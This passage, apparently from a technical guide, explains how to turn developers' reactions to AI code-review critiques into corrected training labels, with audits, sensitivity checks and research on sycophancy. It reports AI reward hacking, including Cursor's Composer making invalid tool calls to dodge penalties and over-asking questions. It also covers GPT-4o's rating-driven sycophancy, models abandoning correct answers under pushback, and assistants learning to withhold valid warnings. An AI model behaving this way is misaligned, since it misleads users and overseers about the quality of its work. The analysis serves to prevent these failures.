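The team can have experts examine a random sample of the undecided cases more thoroughly. If they find that about 65% of the critiques in the sample are valid, the team can label the remaining undecided critiques 0.65 for training, or use a range if the experts can't decide every sampled case. The team should also pick some rebuttals at random for experts to adjudicate. If it investigates only those that look convincing, it won't learn how strongly a typical rebuttal suggests that the critique is wrong.

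### When the judge shares the critic's blind spots

Using a language model for the whole procedure would be much cheaper, but it may have the same gaps in knowledge as the model that wrote the critique. Suppose a library closes database connections automatically, but an assistant without this information warns that a program using the library never closes its connections. A judge model that also lacks this information will accept the warning and rule against a developer who correctly disputes it.

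Don-Yehiya and colleagues found evidence of this connection between repairing and judging. They collected pairs of revisions by Qwen3-8B in which only the one written with feedback had fixed a planted error, and asked Gemini 3 Flash to choose between them. Gemini chose correctly 87.7% of the time on questions where it had been able to repair the error without help, and 72.2% of the time on questions where it had needed the feedback. This gap may exist because some questions are harder for every model, but that would also give a critic and its judge the same weaknesses.

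A stronger judge helps only when it is much stronger than the model it judges. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the right revision in about 81% of Qwen3-8B's pairs, compared with 68% when Qwen3-8B judged its own work. On Gemini 3 Flash's pairs, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash both scored about 54%, because the errors Flash missed were also hard for the stronger model to recognize.

If the judge shares the critic's blind spots, many labels could be wrong. The first group rebutted 160 invalid critiques. A judge that makes independent mistakes 20% of the time would wrongly uphold 32 of them. If the judge lacks the same knowledge as the critic in half of the cases and always fails on those, it would uphold those 80 plus 20% of the other 80, for a total of 96. The assistant would then receive labels that mark its critique as valid in 96 cases where a user had correctly explained its mistake.

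Using a judge from a different company may reduce the overlap, but models trained on similar text can have similar gaps. A team should measure the judge's accuracy on rebutted critiques separately, because its overall accuracy includes many easy cases. It should also let the judge run the code and look up documentation, so that the verdict depends less on what the judge learned in training.

Documentation can also counter a model's tendency to agree with the user. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026), models more often sided with an apparently reliable source than with the user when the two conflicted. But such a source can be outdated or invented, so the judge should retrieve it and check that it covers the right version, rather than rely on a citation in the critique or the rebuttal.

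### When the assistant gives way

When a user rebuts a critique, the assistant often apologizes and withdraws it. Their agreement doesn't confirm that the user was right, because the assistant might have withdrawn a correct critique just as readily.

Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, measured how readily eight language models abandoned their answers when challenged. The models answered multiple-choice questions, and the researchers then challenged each answer with a different one from another model. The original answer was correct in roughly half of the cases, and the challenging answer was correct in the rest. When the challenge was simply "The answer should be" followed by the other answer, the models on average abandoned 75.7% of their correct answers and 92.9% of their wrong ones.

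If the user and the assistant are equally likely to be right beforehand, the probability that the user is right after the assistant gives way is

0.929 / (0.929 + 0.757) = 55%

A model's withdrawal raised the chance that the user was right by only 5 percentage points. A refusal to adopt the user's answer was more informative, because the user was then right only about 23% of the time. These models are from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may be less likely to back down when users disagree, so a team would need to measure the rates for its own assistant.

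The models gave way more often to a longer argument, even when it was wrong. When challenged in a more formal style, they abandoned 16% of their correct answers after seeing only the opposing answer and 45% after seeing the full reasoning behind it. Sometimes mentioning another answer is enough to make a model give way. *Not One Belief* (2026) measured the effect of the user's proposed answer separately from the effect of saying the assistant is wrong, and found that for short factual questions the proposed answer accounted for almost all of the effect.

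The models did better when they compared the two answers side by side, with neither presented as an objection from the user. On average they chose the opposing answer 56% of the time when it was right and 31% when it was wrong. Under the same assumption of equal odds, a model's choice of the opposing answer raises the probability that it is right to 64%. This is still too weak to determine a label, but the improvement supports removing the names and the conversation before a model judges a dispute.

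The log should therefore record the assistant's reply separately, and that reply should not count as a verdict. When Lin and colleagues sorted the CodeRabbit replies, they similarly told GPT-5.1 to classify only what the developer had written, not CodeRabbit's response. If the assistant gives a new reason for withdrawing its critique, someone can check that reason like any other claim.

### Training directly on dissatisfaction

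Some methods skip adjudication and train on the fact that a user was dissatisfied. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DRIFT*, begin from the observation that complaints are more common than praise. In a collection of 88,920 chatbot conversations, GPT-4's labels marked 12% as containing dissatisfaction and 5% as containing satisfaction. DRIFT, which appeared at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026, turns the complaints into training pairs:

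1. The answer that the user complained about becomes the rejected answer.
2. The current model writes a new answer after seeing the complaint and an instruction to improve. This becomes the preferred answer.
3. Training makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one, and the improved model then writes new preferred answers for the next round.

Two rounds raised the WildBench score of a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 from 48.7 to 51.7, and of a 14-billion-parameter version from 55.1 to 58.3. The results were only slightly worse when the model wrote its new answers without seeing the complaints. Most of the benefit thus seems to have come from knowing which answers had disappointed people, and little from the reasons they gave. Models did the scoring on WildBench, so the scores may not fully reflect what the reasons contributed.

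DRIFT's theoretical guarantee assumes that the new answer is better than the rejected one often enough. This is plausible when a chatbot has misunderstood a request, but much less safe for critiques, because the user may be rejecting a valid point. Applied to the prototype developer's reply, DRIFT would treat the accurate comment about error handling as the rejected answer and whatever the assistant wrote after reading the objection as the preferred one. The assistant might well have written that the code is fine.

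Adjudication would make the pairs safer. If a check shows that the critique was wrong, the team can use the pair as DRIFT builds it, provided the new answer is correct. If the critique was right, the team can reverse the pair so that the assistant learns to prefer the valid critique to its withdrawal. The team should leave out undecided cases, because this kind of training requires knowing which answer is better.

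## Checking the corrected labels before training

After a team corrects its labels for exposure, wording and trust, it still has to test the corrections. A model built on the labels can predict next month's acceptances and still keep all of the original bias, so accurate predictions don't show that the corrections worked.

### Why good predictions aren't enough

The tool described earlier shows severe critiques inline and collapses minor ones, and developers accept 54% of the severe critiques and 18% of the minor ones. A model that memorizes these two rates and outputs them as estimates of validity will predict next month's acceptance rates almost perfectly, as long as the display rules stay the same. If the tool starts showing minor critiques inline, developers might accept 54% of them, but the model will still predict 18%.

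*An Offline Metric for the Debiasedness of Click Models* (Deffayet, Hager and colleagues, 2023) describes the same problem in search. If a search engine already ranks results almost perfectly, the most relevant results are also the most prominent. A model that treats raw click rates as relevance will then predict clicks well and even match expert ratings, but it will fail if the order is reversed. The usual tests would miss this because they rely on the assumption that the same ranking policy collected both the training data and the test data (Deffayet, Renders and de Rijke, 2023).

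The following checks look for different errors, so a team should run all of them, starting with the audit.

| Check | What failure looks like |
|---|---|
| Gold labels on a random sample | The corrected labels average well above or below the experts' verdicts |
| Randomized placements | The same kind of critique seems more valid in one placement than in another |
| Planted critiques | Labels for invalid plants average well above 0, or labels for valid ones well below 1 |
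| Calibration by group | The overall average is right, but some users or kinds of critique are far off |
| Sensitivity analysis | A plausible change in θ or ε− reverses a decision |

### How 400 verdicts correct 10,000 labels

Suppose a team has corrected labels for 10,000 critiques, and they average 0.45. It draws 400 of these critiques at random, including ones that nobody answered, and experts judge them without seeing the users' reactions. These should not be the critiques that the team used to estimate its error rates. On the 400, the corrected labels average 0.46 and the gold labels average 0.38. The corrected labels are 0.08 too high on the sample, so the team subtracts 0.08 from the overall average:

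0.45 − (0.46 − 0.38) = 0.37

This is the idea behind prediction-powered inference, a statistical method that combines many imperfect labels with a few correct ones. It requires no assumption about why the imperfect labels are wrong, because the random sample measures their average error directly.

If the differences between the two kinds of label have a standard deviation of 0.6, the standard error is 0.6/√400 = 0.03. The 95% confidence interval is then about 0.31 to 0.43. This excludes the original 0.45, so these labels fail the check.

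The audit has to be random because the labels may be more accurate for some critiques than for others. Suppose users answered 20% of the critiques, and the corrected labels are accurate for those but 0.10 too high for the rest. The average error is then 0.8 × 0.10 = 0.08. Experts who checked only the answered critiques would find no error, and the team would keep the estimate of 0.45. A team can still sample rare kinds of critique more heavily if it records each critique's chance of selection and weights the verdicts accordingly.

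In this example, the team would have gotten a slightly more precise estimate by ignoring the 10,000 reactions. The gold labels alone give an estimate of 0.38 with a standard error of 0.024, because yes/no verdicts with that average have a standard deviation of 0.49. The reactions help when the differences vary less than the verdicts do. If the differences had a standard deviation of 0.3, the standard error would be 0.015, and experts would need to check about 1,000 critiques to match that without the reactions.

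The raw output of the affine correction varies too much for this purpose. In the earlier example of inline critiques, each label was either 1.62 or −0.6, so the differences between the labels and the true verdicts have a standard deviation of about 1. The predictions of a model trained on those labels normally vary less, so the team should use them instead. The model must not have been trained on the audited critiques, or its errors will look smaller than they are.

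Subtracting 0.08 from every label would correct the average, but it wouldn't show which critiques have the wrong labels.

### Randomized placements and planted critiques

If a team assigns critiques to placements at random, the critiques in each placement are equally valid on average, so the corrected estimates should agree. Suppose the team assigns 1,000 critiques to each placement and corrects for exposure but not for trust. With the rates used earlier, it would estimate a validity of 40% for inline critiques and 24% for collapsed ones. The gap is about five times its standard error, so the corrected labels clearly fail the check.

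Disagreement between the two placements is stronger evidence against the corrected labels than agreement is for them. Several sets of error rates can fit the same log, and each gives the same answer in both placements, so the team can't use this check to tell which set is right. The team should also run the check on new reactions, because a model can fit the old ones closely enough to make the placements agree.

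Planted critiques test whether the corrected labels have the right average. The team shows users some critiques it already knows to be valid or invalid, and applies its usual correction to their reactions. Suppose the correction assumes that developers accept 27% of invalid inline critiques (β = 0.27, with α = 0.45), but they accept 72 of 200 planted invalid ones, or 36%. The corrected labels for those 200 then average (0.36 − 0.27) / 0.45 = 0.20, when they should average 0. The standard error is about 0.07, so chance is an unlikely explanation, and the assumed 27% is probably too low.

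Planted false critiques are useful only if they resemble the assistant's real mistakes. An invented error may be easier to notice than a natural one, so the best critiques to plant are ones the assistant wrote and experts have already found to be wrong. Developers should know that the tool sometimes runs such tests, and the team should withdraw every false critique before the code merges.

### Calibration by user and by critique

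Labels are calibrated if they match the share of critiques that are valid. They can be calibrated overall but badly wrong for particular groups, as when the pooled correction overrated critiques with citations. The team should therefore repeat the audit comparison for each important kind of critique and group of users.

Niu, Yan and Wen (2025), in *Addressing Personalized Bias for Unbiased Learning to Rank*, observe that existing corrections for search logs often assume an "average" user, and propose an estimator that accounts for differences in users' browsing habits. For critiques, checking calibration separately by users' role or experience would show whether such an estimator is needed.

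Small groups make the check imprecise. If the 400 audited critiques fall evenly into four groups, each group's average error has a standard error of 0.06, so only errors above about 0.12 will stand out. A team that checks 20 groups should also expect about one to look wrong by chance.

The audit can also show whether the labels still reflect the tool's own assessments. Deffayet and colleagues propose a measure of whether a model's relevance scores follow the old ranking system's scores more closely than true relevance can explain. In partly simulated experiments, the measure helped them predict which models would do well on new rankings. A simpler check for critiques uses only those that experts found invalid, and compares the average corrected label of the critiques the tool rated with high confidence to the average for the rest. Both averages should be about 0. If the high-confidence average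 is 0.2, the correction has not removed all the bias caused by users' trust in the tool.

### Finding where the conclusion flips

Some uncertainty about exposure (θ) and false acceptance (ε−) will remain after these checks, so a sensitivity analysis recalculates the result for a range of plausible values. For example, developers accepted 36% of the inline performance warnings, which are worth posting if more than 25% are valid. If the true acceptance rate is held at 0.8, the estimated validity is (0.36/θ − ε−) / (0.8 − ε−).

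| | ε− = 0.25 | ε− = 0.30 | ε− = 0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| θ = 0.8 | 36% | 30% | 22% |
| θ = 0.9 | 27% | 20% | 11% |
| θ = 1.0 | 20% | 12% | 2% |

The team's best estimates are θ = 0.9 and ε− = 0.3, which suggest that the tool should stop posting these warnings. The conclusion reverses if ε− is below about 0.27 or θ is below about 0.85. A team should report these two thresholds along with the estimate of 20%. If its data can't rule out an exposure of 0.8, it doesn't yet know whether to post the warnings.

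### What happened on Baidu's logs

Search researchers had their best chance to test these corrections on real users when the Chinese search engine Baidu released a log of 1.2 billion search sessions and expert ratings of about 400,000 results. In the original experiments on this data, none of four corrections clearly beat a model trained on raw clicks. But those experiments had problems, as Hager, Deffayet and colleagues (2024) showed in *Unbiased Learning to Rank Meets Reality* when they found that even a random ordering scored higher than all the published models.

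They cleaned the data and repeated the comparison with six corrections, training on 1.8 million sessions and testing on 6,985 searches with expert ratings. The table gives the results for models that used features from the researchers' own language model. The score, DCG@10, adds up the relevance of the top ten results, weighting those near the top more heavily. A random order scores 6.69.

| How the model learns | Raw clicks | Corrected clicks |
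|---|---|---|
| From one result at a time | 7.55 | 7.44 to 7.66 |
| From whole lists of results | 7.84 | 7.89 |
| With LambdaRank, a method that focuses on the order of pairs | 8.23 | 8.22 |

The corrections changed the score by about 0.1 at most, while the choice of learning method changed it by about 0.7. BM25, an old formula that matches the words in a search to those on a page and uses no clicks, scored 9.54. When Hager and colleagues applied corrections while training language models from scratch, one correction raised the score from 7.25 to 7.46, but another lowered it from 8.48 to 7.45.

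Every correction tested improved click prediction, so a team that judged success by how well it predicted reactions would have concluded that the corrections worked.

The corrections can be defended on several grounds, most of which Hager and colleagues raise themselves. The models learned from the top ten results, but the experts also rated results from much further down. Only 13% of the rated searches appeared in the training clicks. Baidu's ranking was already strong, which makes relevance hard to separate from position, and the tested methods corrected only for position. The metric may also be at fault, because experts may not want the same results as the people who searched. The researchers stress that their findings apply to one dataset, not the whole field.

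These replies are reasonable, but they only explain why a good correction might fail the test. They don't show that the corrections were good. A team working with critiques can avoid the worst of the data problems by drawing its audit sample from the same critiques as its training labels. The reply about experts is less convincing when the target is validity, because a user's preference can't make a factual claim true. It still applies fully when the target is usefulness, so the team should then ask users to judge the audit sample.

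Later work on Baidu's clicks found small improvements from richer models of behavior. In *Unbiased Learning to Rank with Query-Level Click Propensity Estimation*, Yu, Bi and colleagues (2025) noticed that people rarely click more than two results, even when many are relevant. So their method weights each click by the chance that the search would get any click, as well as by exposure. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking, raw clicks scored 0.495, exposure weighting 0.493 and the new method 0.502. Critiques may need a similar correction, since a developer who has fixed two comments may leave a third valid one for later.

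*RewardRank* (2025), which learns from whether a page of results got any click, reports a DCG@10 of 8.42, compared with 8.23 for LambdaRank on raw clicks. In *Advancing Neural Click Models for Unbiased Learning-to-Rank*, Hager (2026) found that some models of how users browse a whole page can rank Baidu's results better than the two-tower models common in industry. Hager also concludes that simple corrections don't work well when used as black boxes.

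### Language-model annotations against clicks

A team could also skip the reactions and ask a language model to label everything. Yu, Bi and colleagues (2026) tested this for search in *Can LLM Annotations Replace User Clicks for Learning to Rank?*, using Qwen2.5-32B to rate about 2.6 million results for relevance. This took 7.6 hours on eight GPUs when they gave the model each list of results together. They then trained the same kind of ranking model on either these ratings or corrected clicks. The table shows scores against human ratings on Baidu data. A perfect ranking again scores 1.

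| Searches | Corrected clicks | Language-model ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent | 0.627 | 0.620 |
| Medium | 0.638 | 0.654 |
| Rare | 0.571 | 0.621 |
| All | 0.606 | 0.631 |

Yu and colleagues suggest that clicks show which sites people consider authoritative or well made, which matters when a frequent search has many relevant results. The language model is better at judging whether a page matches a search. Training on both clicks and the model's judgments scored 0.633 overall, slightly better than training on either alone. On a second dataset, from the search engine Sogou, correcting clicks only for position did no better than using raw clicks.

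Most AI critiques resemble rare searches in that each appears once and gets few reactions, if any, so language-model labels may compete strongly with corrected reactions. However, the comparison may overstate the quality of these labels, because the language model followed the same rating guidelines as the human raters whose scores determined the outcome. The model was also more lenient than people and labeled far fewer search results irrelevant. Hager cites evidence that language-model judges tend to favor text from other language models, which is a particular concern when a language model wrote the critique. A judge can also miss the same problems as the critic.

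A team doesn't need to decide in advance whether the corrected labels or a language model's labels are better, because the audit works for any source of labels. The team can replace the corrected labels in the formula with the model's and see which have smaller and steadier errors.

### Simulated users who follow the rules

Corrections usually look much better in simulations than they did on Baidu's logs. One reason is that researchers often generate the simulated reactions from the same equation that the correction reverses, as in the tests of ImplicitRM. Such a test can show that the mathematics and code are right and how much data the method needs, but not whether real users react as the equation assumes.

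Simulations can also introduce problems. To imitate a strong search engine, some researchers sorted results directly by expert ratings. In their study of two-tower models, Hager and colleagues showed that this sorting uses information the trained model can't get from its features, which biases the model's estimates. Researchers had taken the resulting drop in performance as a sign that strong search engines spoil the data.

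A simulation is more informative when it deliberately breaks the assumptions. *Safe, Efficient, and Robust Reinforcement Learning for Ranking and Diffusion Models* (2025) first simulates users who follow the trust-bias model, then adversarial users who mostly click on irrelevant results. A team working with critiques could simulate developers who trust citations too much, or who stop reading after two comments, and check whether its audit detects the resulting errors.

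The word "unbiased" may overstate what the correction achieves. *Reaching the End of Unbiasedness* (2022) shows that current methods can correct only certain kinds of click behavior, and recommends the terms "debiased" or "click-based" instead. A team can be more specific by calling its labels "corrected for exposure and trust".

### When the experts disagree

All of these checks treat the gold labels as correct, but experts make mistakes too. If 35% of critiques are valid, and experts reject 10% of the valid ones and approve 10% of the invalid ones, they will report that 38% are valid. A larger audit would reduce the random error in that estimate but not the bias of 3 percentage points.

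Having two experts judge some of the critiques independently shows how often this might be happening, although it won't reveal mistakes they both make. If they disagree because they understood the target differently, the team should rewrite the definition and have them judge the affected critiques again. If they lacked context, somebody should ask the code's owner. If one of them missed something, a test or a third expert can usually settle the disagreement.

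Experts will leave some critiques undecided, and dropping those would make the audit sample less random. Suppose experts settle 360 of 400 critiques and find 137 valid, or 38% of those settled. The valid share of the whole sample could then be anywhere from 34%, if none of the other 40 are valid, to 44%, if all of them are. The team should report that range and shouldn't expect the corrected labels to be more certain than the experts are.

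### When gold labels are the better buy

Reactions are free to collect, but many carry little information about validity. For the inline critiques used earlier, of which 20% are valid, 1,000 reactions estimate validity about as precisely as 140 gold labels. This number depends heavily on how well readers tell valid critiques from invalid ones. For critiques without citations, where readers accepted 80% of the valid ones and 10% of the invalid ones, 1,000 reactions match the precision of about 375 gold labels. For critiques with citations, where readers accepted half of the invalid ones, 1,000 reactions match only about 47.

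If an expert needs 15 minutes per critique, 1,000 reactions to critiques with citations replace about 12 hours of expert work. This figure is optimistic because it assumes the team already knows the exposure and error rates exactly, and learning them also takes gold labels. A team with a few thousand reactions of this kind should probably just pay experts for labels. A team with millions of reactions, or with many kinds of critique that depend on project knowledge, has more reason to correct the reactions.

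A model may learn more from many rough labels than from a few good ones, so the team shouldn't judge training labels by precision alone. It can test this by training the same model on raw acceptances, corrected labels, language-model labels and gold labels, separately and in combination. It should score every version on audited critiques that none of them trained on. If adding the corrected labels doesn't improve on the gold labels alone, the team should leave them out and spend the money on more expert verdicts.

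## Training on the labels as users and model change

Labels that pass an audit can still do damage, because training rewards an assistant for exploiting whatever bias remains in them. How much damage they do depends on how the team uses them.

### Three uses for the same labels

Suppose the labels overrate critiques that cite documentation, as the pooled correction did.

| Use | Effect of the bias | How to undo it |
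|---|---|---|
| Filtering which critiques users see | Users see too many critiques with citations and miss valid ones without | Change the threshold |
| Training a reward model, then training the assistant on its scores | The assistant learns to add citations | Discard the reward model and retrain the assistant |
| Updating the assistant directly from reactions | The same, but within hours and with no separate model to test first | Restore an earlier version |

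A filter does the least harm because it can't change what the assistant writes. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) cites a 2022 finding that GitHub Copilot scored its code suggestions with a simple model that used 11 features and skipped those that scored below 15%. A team can correct such a threshold in minutes. A filter still affects its own training data, as Atlassian's comment ranker does, because users can't react to what it hides.

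A reward model can do more harm because the assistant may learn to write whatever scores well, including kinds of critique that never appeared in the log. The team can at least test the reward model on planted critiques before using it.

A direct update skips that test. Cursor trains Tab, which suggests a programmer's next edit, in this way. In a simplified version of its reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If users accept a suggestion with probability p, its average reward is

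0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so the model should show it only if p is above 25%. The version trained this way made 21% fewer suggestions, with a 28% higher acceptance rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01, users accepted about as many suggestions as before, and the model had mostly dropped the ones they didn't want. That is a good result for code suggestions, but people also refuse critiques that are valid.

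### Why the assistant learns to stay quiet

Suppose a team gives an assistant a reward of +1 when a user accepts its critique, −1 when the user rebuts it, and 0 when the user reacts in any other way or the assistant raises no critique. In the table, the contested critique is about a rare crash, and the trivial one is about a spelling mistake.

| | Contested critique | Trivial critique |
|---|---|---|
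| Probability that it is valid | 90% | 95% |
| Accepted | 35% | 60% |
| Rebutted | 45% | 5% |
| Reward from reactions | 0.35 − 0.45 = −0.10 | 0.60 − 0.05 = +0.55 |
| Corrected for exposure (θ = 0.8) | −0.13 | +0.69 |
| Reward for validity (+1 if valid, −1 if not) | 0.90 − 0.10 = +0.80 | 0.95 − 0.05 = +0.90 |

An assistant trained on the reactions will point out the spelling mistake and keep quiet about the crash. Correcting for exposure divides each reward by a positive number, which can't turn a negative reward into a positive one, so the assistant would still do better by keeping quiet about the crash.

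If the target is validity, both critiques are worth raising, but the trivial one still scores slightly higher. An assistant with room for only a few comments might therefore fill it with spelling mistakes. Weighting by usefulness fixes this. If a valid crash warning saves an hour and an invalid one wastes 20 minutes, the contested critique saves an average of 52 minutes, while the trivial one might save one minute.

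The validity estimate must use error rates measured on contested critiques. With the pooled rates from the earlier inline example (α = 0.45 and β = 0.27), the estimate would be (0.35 − 0.27) / 0.45 = 18% instead of 90%. The reward for validity would then be −0.64, a stronger incentive against raising such critiques than the raw reactions gave. Critiques that users often rebut should therefore be among the first to get gold labels.

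GitHub had a similar problem with code suggestions. *The road to better completions* explains that the company originally optimized Copilot for acceptance, then realized that this could favor many short, simple suggestions. It began also optimizing for how many suggested characters stayed in the code. An early version of its reinforcement learning then produced long suggestions with too many comments, so GitHub added a penalty for unnecessary ones.

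### Cursor's five-hour training cycle

Cursor also updates Composer, its coding agent, directly from users' reactions. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, published in March 2026, describe a cycle of about five hours:

1. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current version.
2. It converts users' responses into rewards and adjusts the model's weights.
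3. It runs the new version through a set of tests to look for regressions.
4. If the results are good, it releases the new version.

In a live comparison, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and the agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often. Response times also fell by 10.3%, so some users may have complained less because they waited less.

Composer uses tool calls to read files and run commands. Cursor originally dropped examples with an invalid call from the training data, so Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which let it avoid the negative reward.

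This is a missing-data problem in which the model's behavior determines which cases are missing. Suppose an agent succeeds on 200 of 1,000 hard tasks and breaks the tool call on 700 of the other 800. Dropping the broken calls leaves 200 successes and 100 failures in the training data, so the success rate appears to be 67% instead of 20%. Exposure weighting can't correct this, because the outcome affects whether a case enters the data. Cursor fixed the problem by counting broken calls as negative examples.

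If the team drops undecided disputes, an assistant that writes critiques could learn to avoid negative labels by being vague, because no test can refute a claim like "This function may cause problems in some conditions." The team should count a critique as a failure if it is too vague to check, and give other undecided cases an estimated label.

In the other failure, Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because part of its reward depended on the edits it made and it received no penalty for code it didn't write. Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous, but this reward never discouraged it from asking too much. When Cursor's monitoring showed that Composer was editing less, Cursor changed the reward. The contested critique creates the same incentive, since the model receives 0 for staying quiet and less than 0 for speaking up.

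Jackson and colleagues argue that training on real users makes such tricks easier to catch. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, but people trying to get work done will notice that something is wrong, so each trick becomes, in effect, a bug report. This argument is reasonable for a coding agent because its users soon find out whether it did the task.

The argument is much weaker for critiques, because users can report only the problems they notice. If a reviewer stops warning about rare crashes, developers get shorter and more pleasant reviews, and they may have nothing to complain about until the software fails months later. The argument also assumes, as Jackson and colleagues acknowledge, that the reward captures what users want. Even with Composer, Cursor caught the unnecessary questions through monitoring.

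Monitoring is still necessary when tests replace users. Cursor trained Composer 2.5 on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as Composer 2, and used software tests as the reward for some of the Composer 2.5 tasks. Cursor reports that training on so many synthetic tasks can also lead to unexpected reward hacking.

### An update that users liked

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It calls this an early assessment, so how much the ratings contributed is uncertain.

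The mistake came from using user approval as the target, since users can like answers that are bad for them. Before the release, OpenAI ran an A/B test, which gives different versions to different groups of users, and the people who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because of the positive signals from users. A larger or more representative sample would have measured the same approval more precisely, but it would not have prevented the mistake.

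*Who's in Charge?* (2026) found the same pattern in more than 500,000 rated conversations with Anthropic's Claude. Conversations that a language model flagged as ones that could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions drew a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. Ratings were also above average when users showed signs of having adopted a false belief, but below average when users had acted on Claude's advice in ways they often regretted. People can't mark down a mistake they haven't noticed. However, the ratings come only from people who chose to give them, and they apply to whole conversations.

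Training can greatly enlarge a modest preference for agreement. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyze the standard method, which raises a model's reward while limiting how far it moves from the original model. In the ideal solution, the probability of each reply grows in proportion to e^(βr), where r is its reward and β is the strength of the optimization. Suppose every reply that agrees with a user's false belief earns d more than every reply that corrects it. Then

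odds of agreeing after training = odds before × e^(βd)

A model that originally agrees 30% of the time will agree 54% of the time if βd is 1, and 76% if βd is 2. A model that originally agrees only 1% of the time will rise to 3% and 7% respectively, so a model that is confident of the facts has some protection. Using the reward only to choose among finished replies has a similar effect. If the 30% model writes four replies and the team always picks the one with the highest reward, the chosen reply will agree 1 − 0.7⁴ = 76% of the time.

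Shapira and colleagues propose reducing the reward for agreement just enough to keep sycophancy from rising above its original level. To apply this penalty to critiques, the team would need to know which rebuttals are wrong, because an assistant should agree with the correct ones. Adjudicated rebuttals provide that information.

Removing the bias from inside a reward model is less dependable. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five reward models on cases where they had initially preferred the right answer. When a user suggested a wrong answer, the models switched to it in 12% to 87% of cases, depending on the model and the test. A correction to the models' internal representations cut one switching rate from 36.5% to 16.0% but raised another from 75.6% to 88.7%.

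### How assistants respond to pushback

On questions with a checkable answer, the newest models usually stand by correct work when a user says it is wrong. *TrussTutor-Bench* (2026) gave models correct student solutions to engineering problems about forces in structures, along with a student's claim that the work was wrong. Gemini 4 Argon confirmed the correct work 98.5% of the time, GPT-6 Astra 96.5% and Claude Fable 5.1 92.5%, compared with 70.5% for the older Gemini 3.1 Pro. But when the proprietary models had solved a problem themselves, they still rejected a correct solution to it 12.4% of the time.

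Small models do much worse. In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026), two models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters switched from a right answer to a wrong one in about 42% of challenges. The same challenges led them to correct only about 13% of wrong answers.

Whether pushback helps overall depends on both rates. If a model is right with probability a, abandons right answers at rate c and repairs wrong ones at rate r, pushback raises its accuracy when

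(1 − a) × r > a × c

For the two small models, this holds only if they were right less than about 24% of the time to begin with.

The effect of pushback also depends on how long the model's reply can be. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, challenged a 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 without giving it a reason. When the model had at most 96 tokens to reply, its accuracy stayed the same or fell slightly. With 1,024 tokens, it corrected 43% of its wrong answers, and its accuracy rose by 5.7 percentage points. Training an assistant never to give way would therefore remove useful corrections, so a team should measure c and r separately.

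A model has more room to agree with the user when it gives advice. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) found sycophancy in 18% of conversations where the user pushed back and 9% of those where they didn't. Pushback may not have caused the difference, since people may push back more in difficult conversations. Anthropic then trained newer models on invented relationship problems. Another copy of Claude graded the answers against written principles instead of relying on users' approval. Sycophancy in relationship guidance fell by half between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, although other changes to the model may have contributed.

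Progress on factual questions may not carry over to questions of judgment. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) tested models released up to September 2026 and found that all of them gave more reasons for a user's initial leaning than against it, with no significant trend over time. Critiques involve both facts and judgment, so a team should test its assistant on both.

An assistant that gives in to users creates more work when it can also edit the code. In *Your Wish Is My Commit* (2026), coding agents that were repeatedly asked for improvements kept changing code that was already sound. GPT-5.4 removed as many as 13 of its own earlier additions from a single codebase. Someone has to review each of these edits and maintain any that reach the final code.

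### Why old estimates expire

Exposure (θ) and the two acceptance rates (ε+ and ε−) describe how people react to one version of an assistant. Each new release can change which critiques people see, how much they trust them and which ones they rebut.

Users also change as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, let it run without approving individual actions in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns to about 9%. Experienced users seem to check fewer steps and intervene when something looks wrong, though people who stay for 750 sessions may also have been more trusting from the start. Either way, error rates measured on newcomers won't apply to a team of experienced users.

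When users trust an assistant more, its critiques can seem to have improved even if they haven't. In the earlier inline example, 20% of critiques were valid and developers accepted 36%. Suppose a new release sounds more authoritative, and the false acceptance rate rises from 0.3 to 0.4 while everything else stays the same. Developers will then accept 0.9 × (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.8) = 43% of the critiques. If the team still uses the old error rates, it will estimate validity at (0.43 − 0.27) / 0.45 = 36% and conclude that validity has nearly doubled. Further training would then reward the authoritative tone.

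Real improvements in the assistant also make old estimates outdated. In the earlier example of rebuttals, if a release raised the share of critiques that are valid from 60% to 80%, a rebutted critique's chance of being valid would rise from 27% to 50%. A team that kept using 27% would penalize the improved assistant for many valid critiques.

The people who give feedback may change as well. *Who's in Charge?* notes that as a model makes fewer basic mistakes, users may complain about them less, so other kinds of conversation would make up a larger share of the ratings.

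When Atlassian switched the model that wrote its review comments from GPT-4o to Claude Sonnet 3.5 and kept the same ranker, the share of comments followed by a changed line stayed steady. But changes in users' trust and the comments' accuracy can cancel out, so a steady share doesn't show that either stayed the same.

Gold labels last longer than the corrections. If experts found a critique valid for a particular version of the code, that verdict stays true after a new release, and the team can keep training on it. But the team needs to measure again how reactions relate to validity.

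### Safeguards for frequent updates

A team can keep its estimates current by continuing to place a small share of minor critiques, such as 2%, at random in every release. It can also keep a random group of users on the previous version for a while and show both groups the same planted critiques. If users of the new version accept more of the invalid ones, trust has risen and the old ε− no longer applies.

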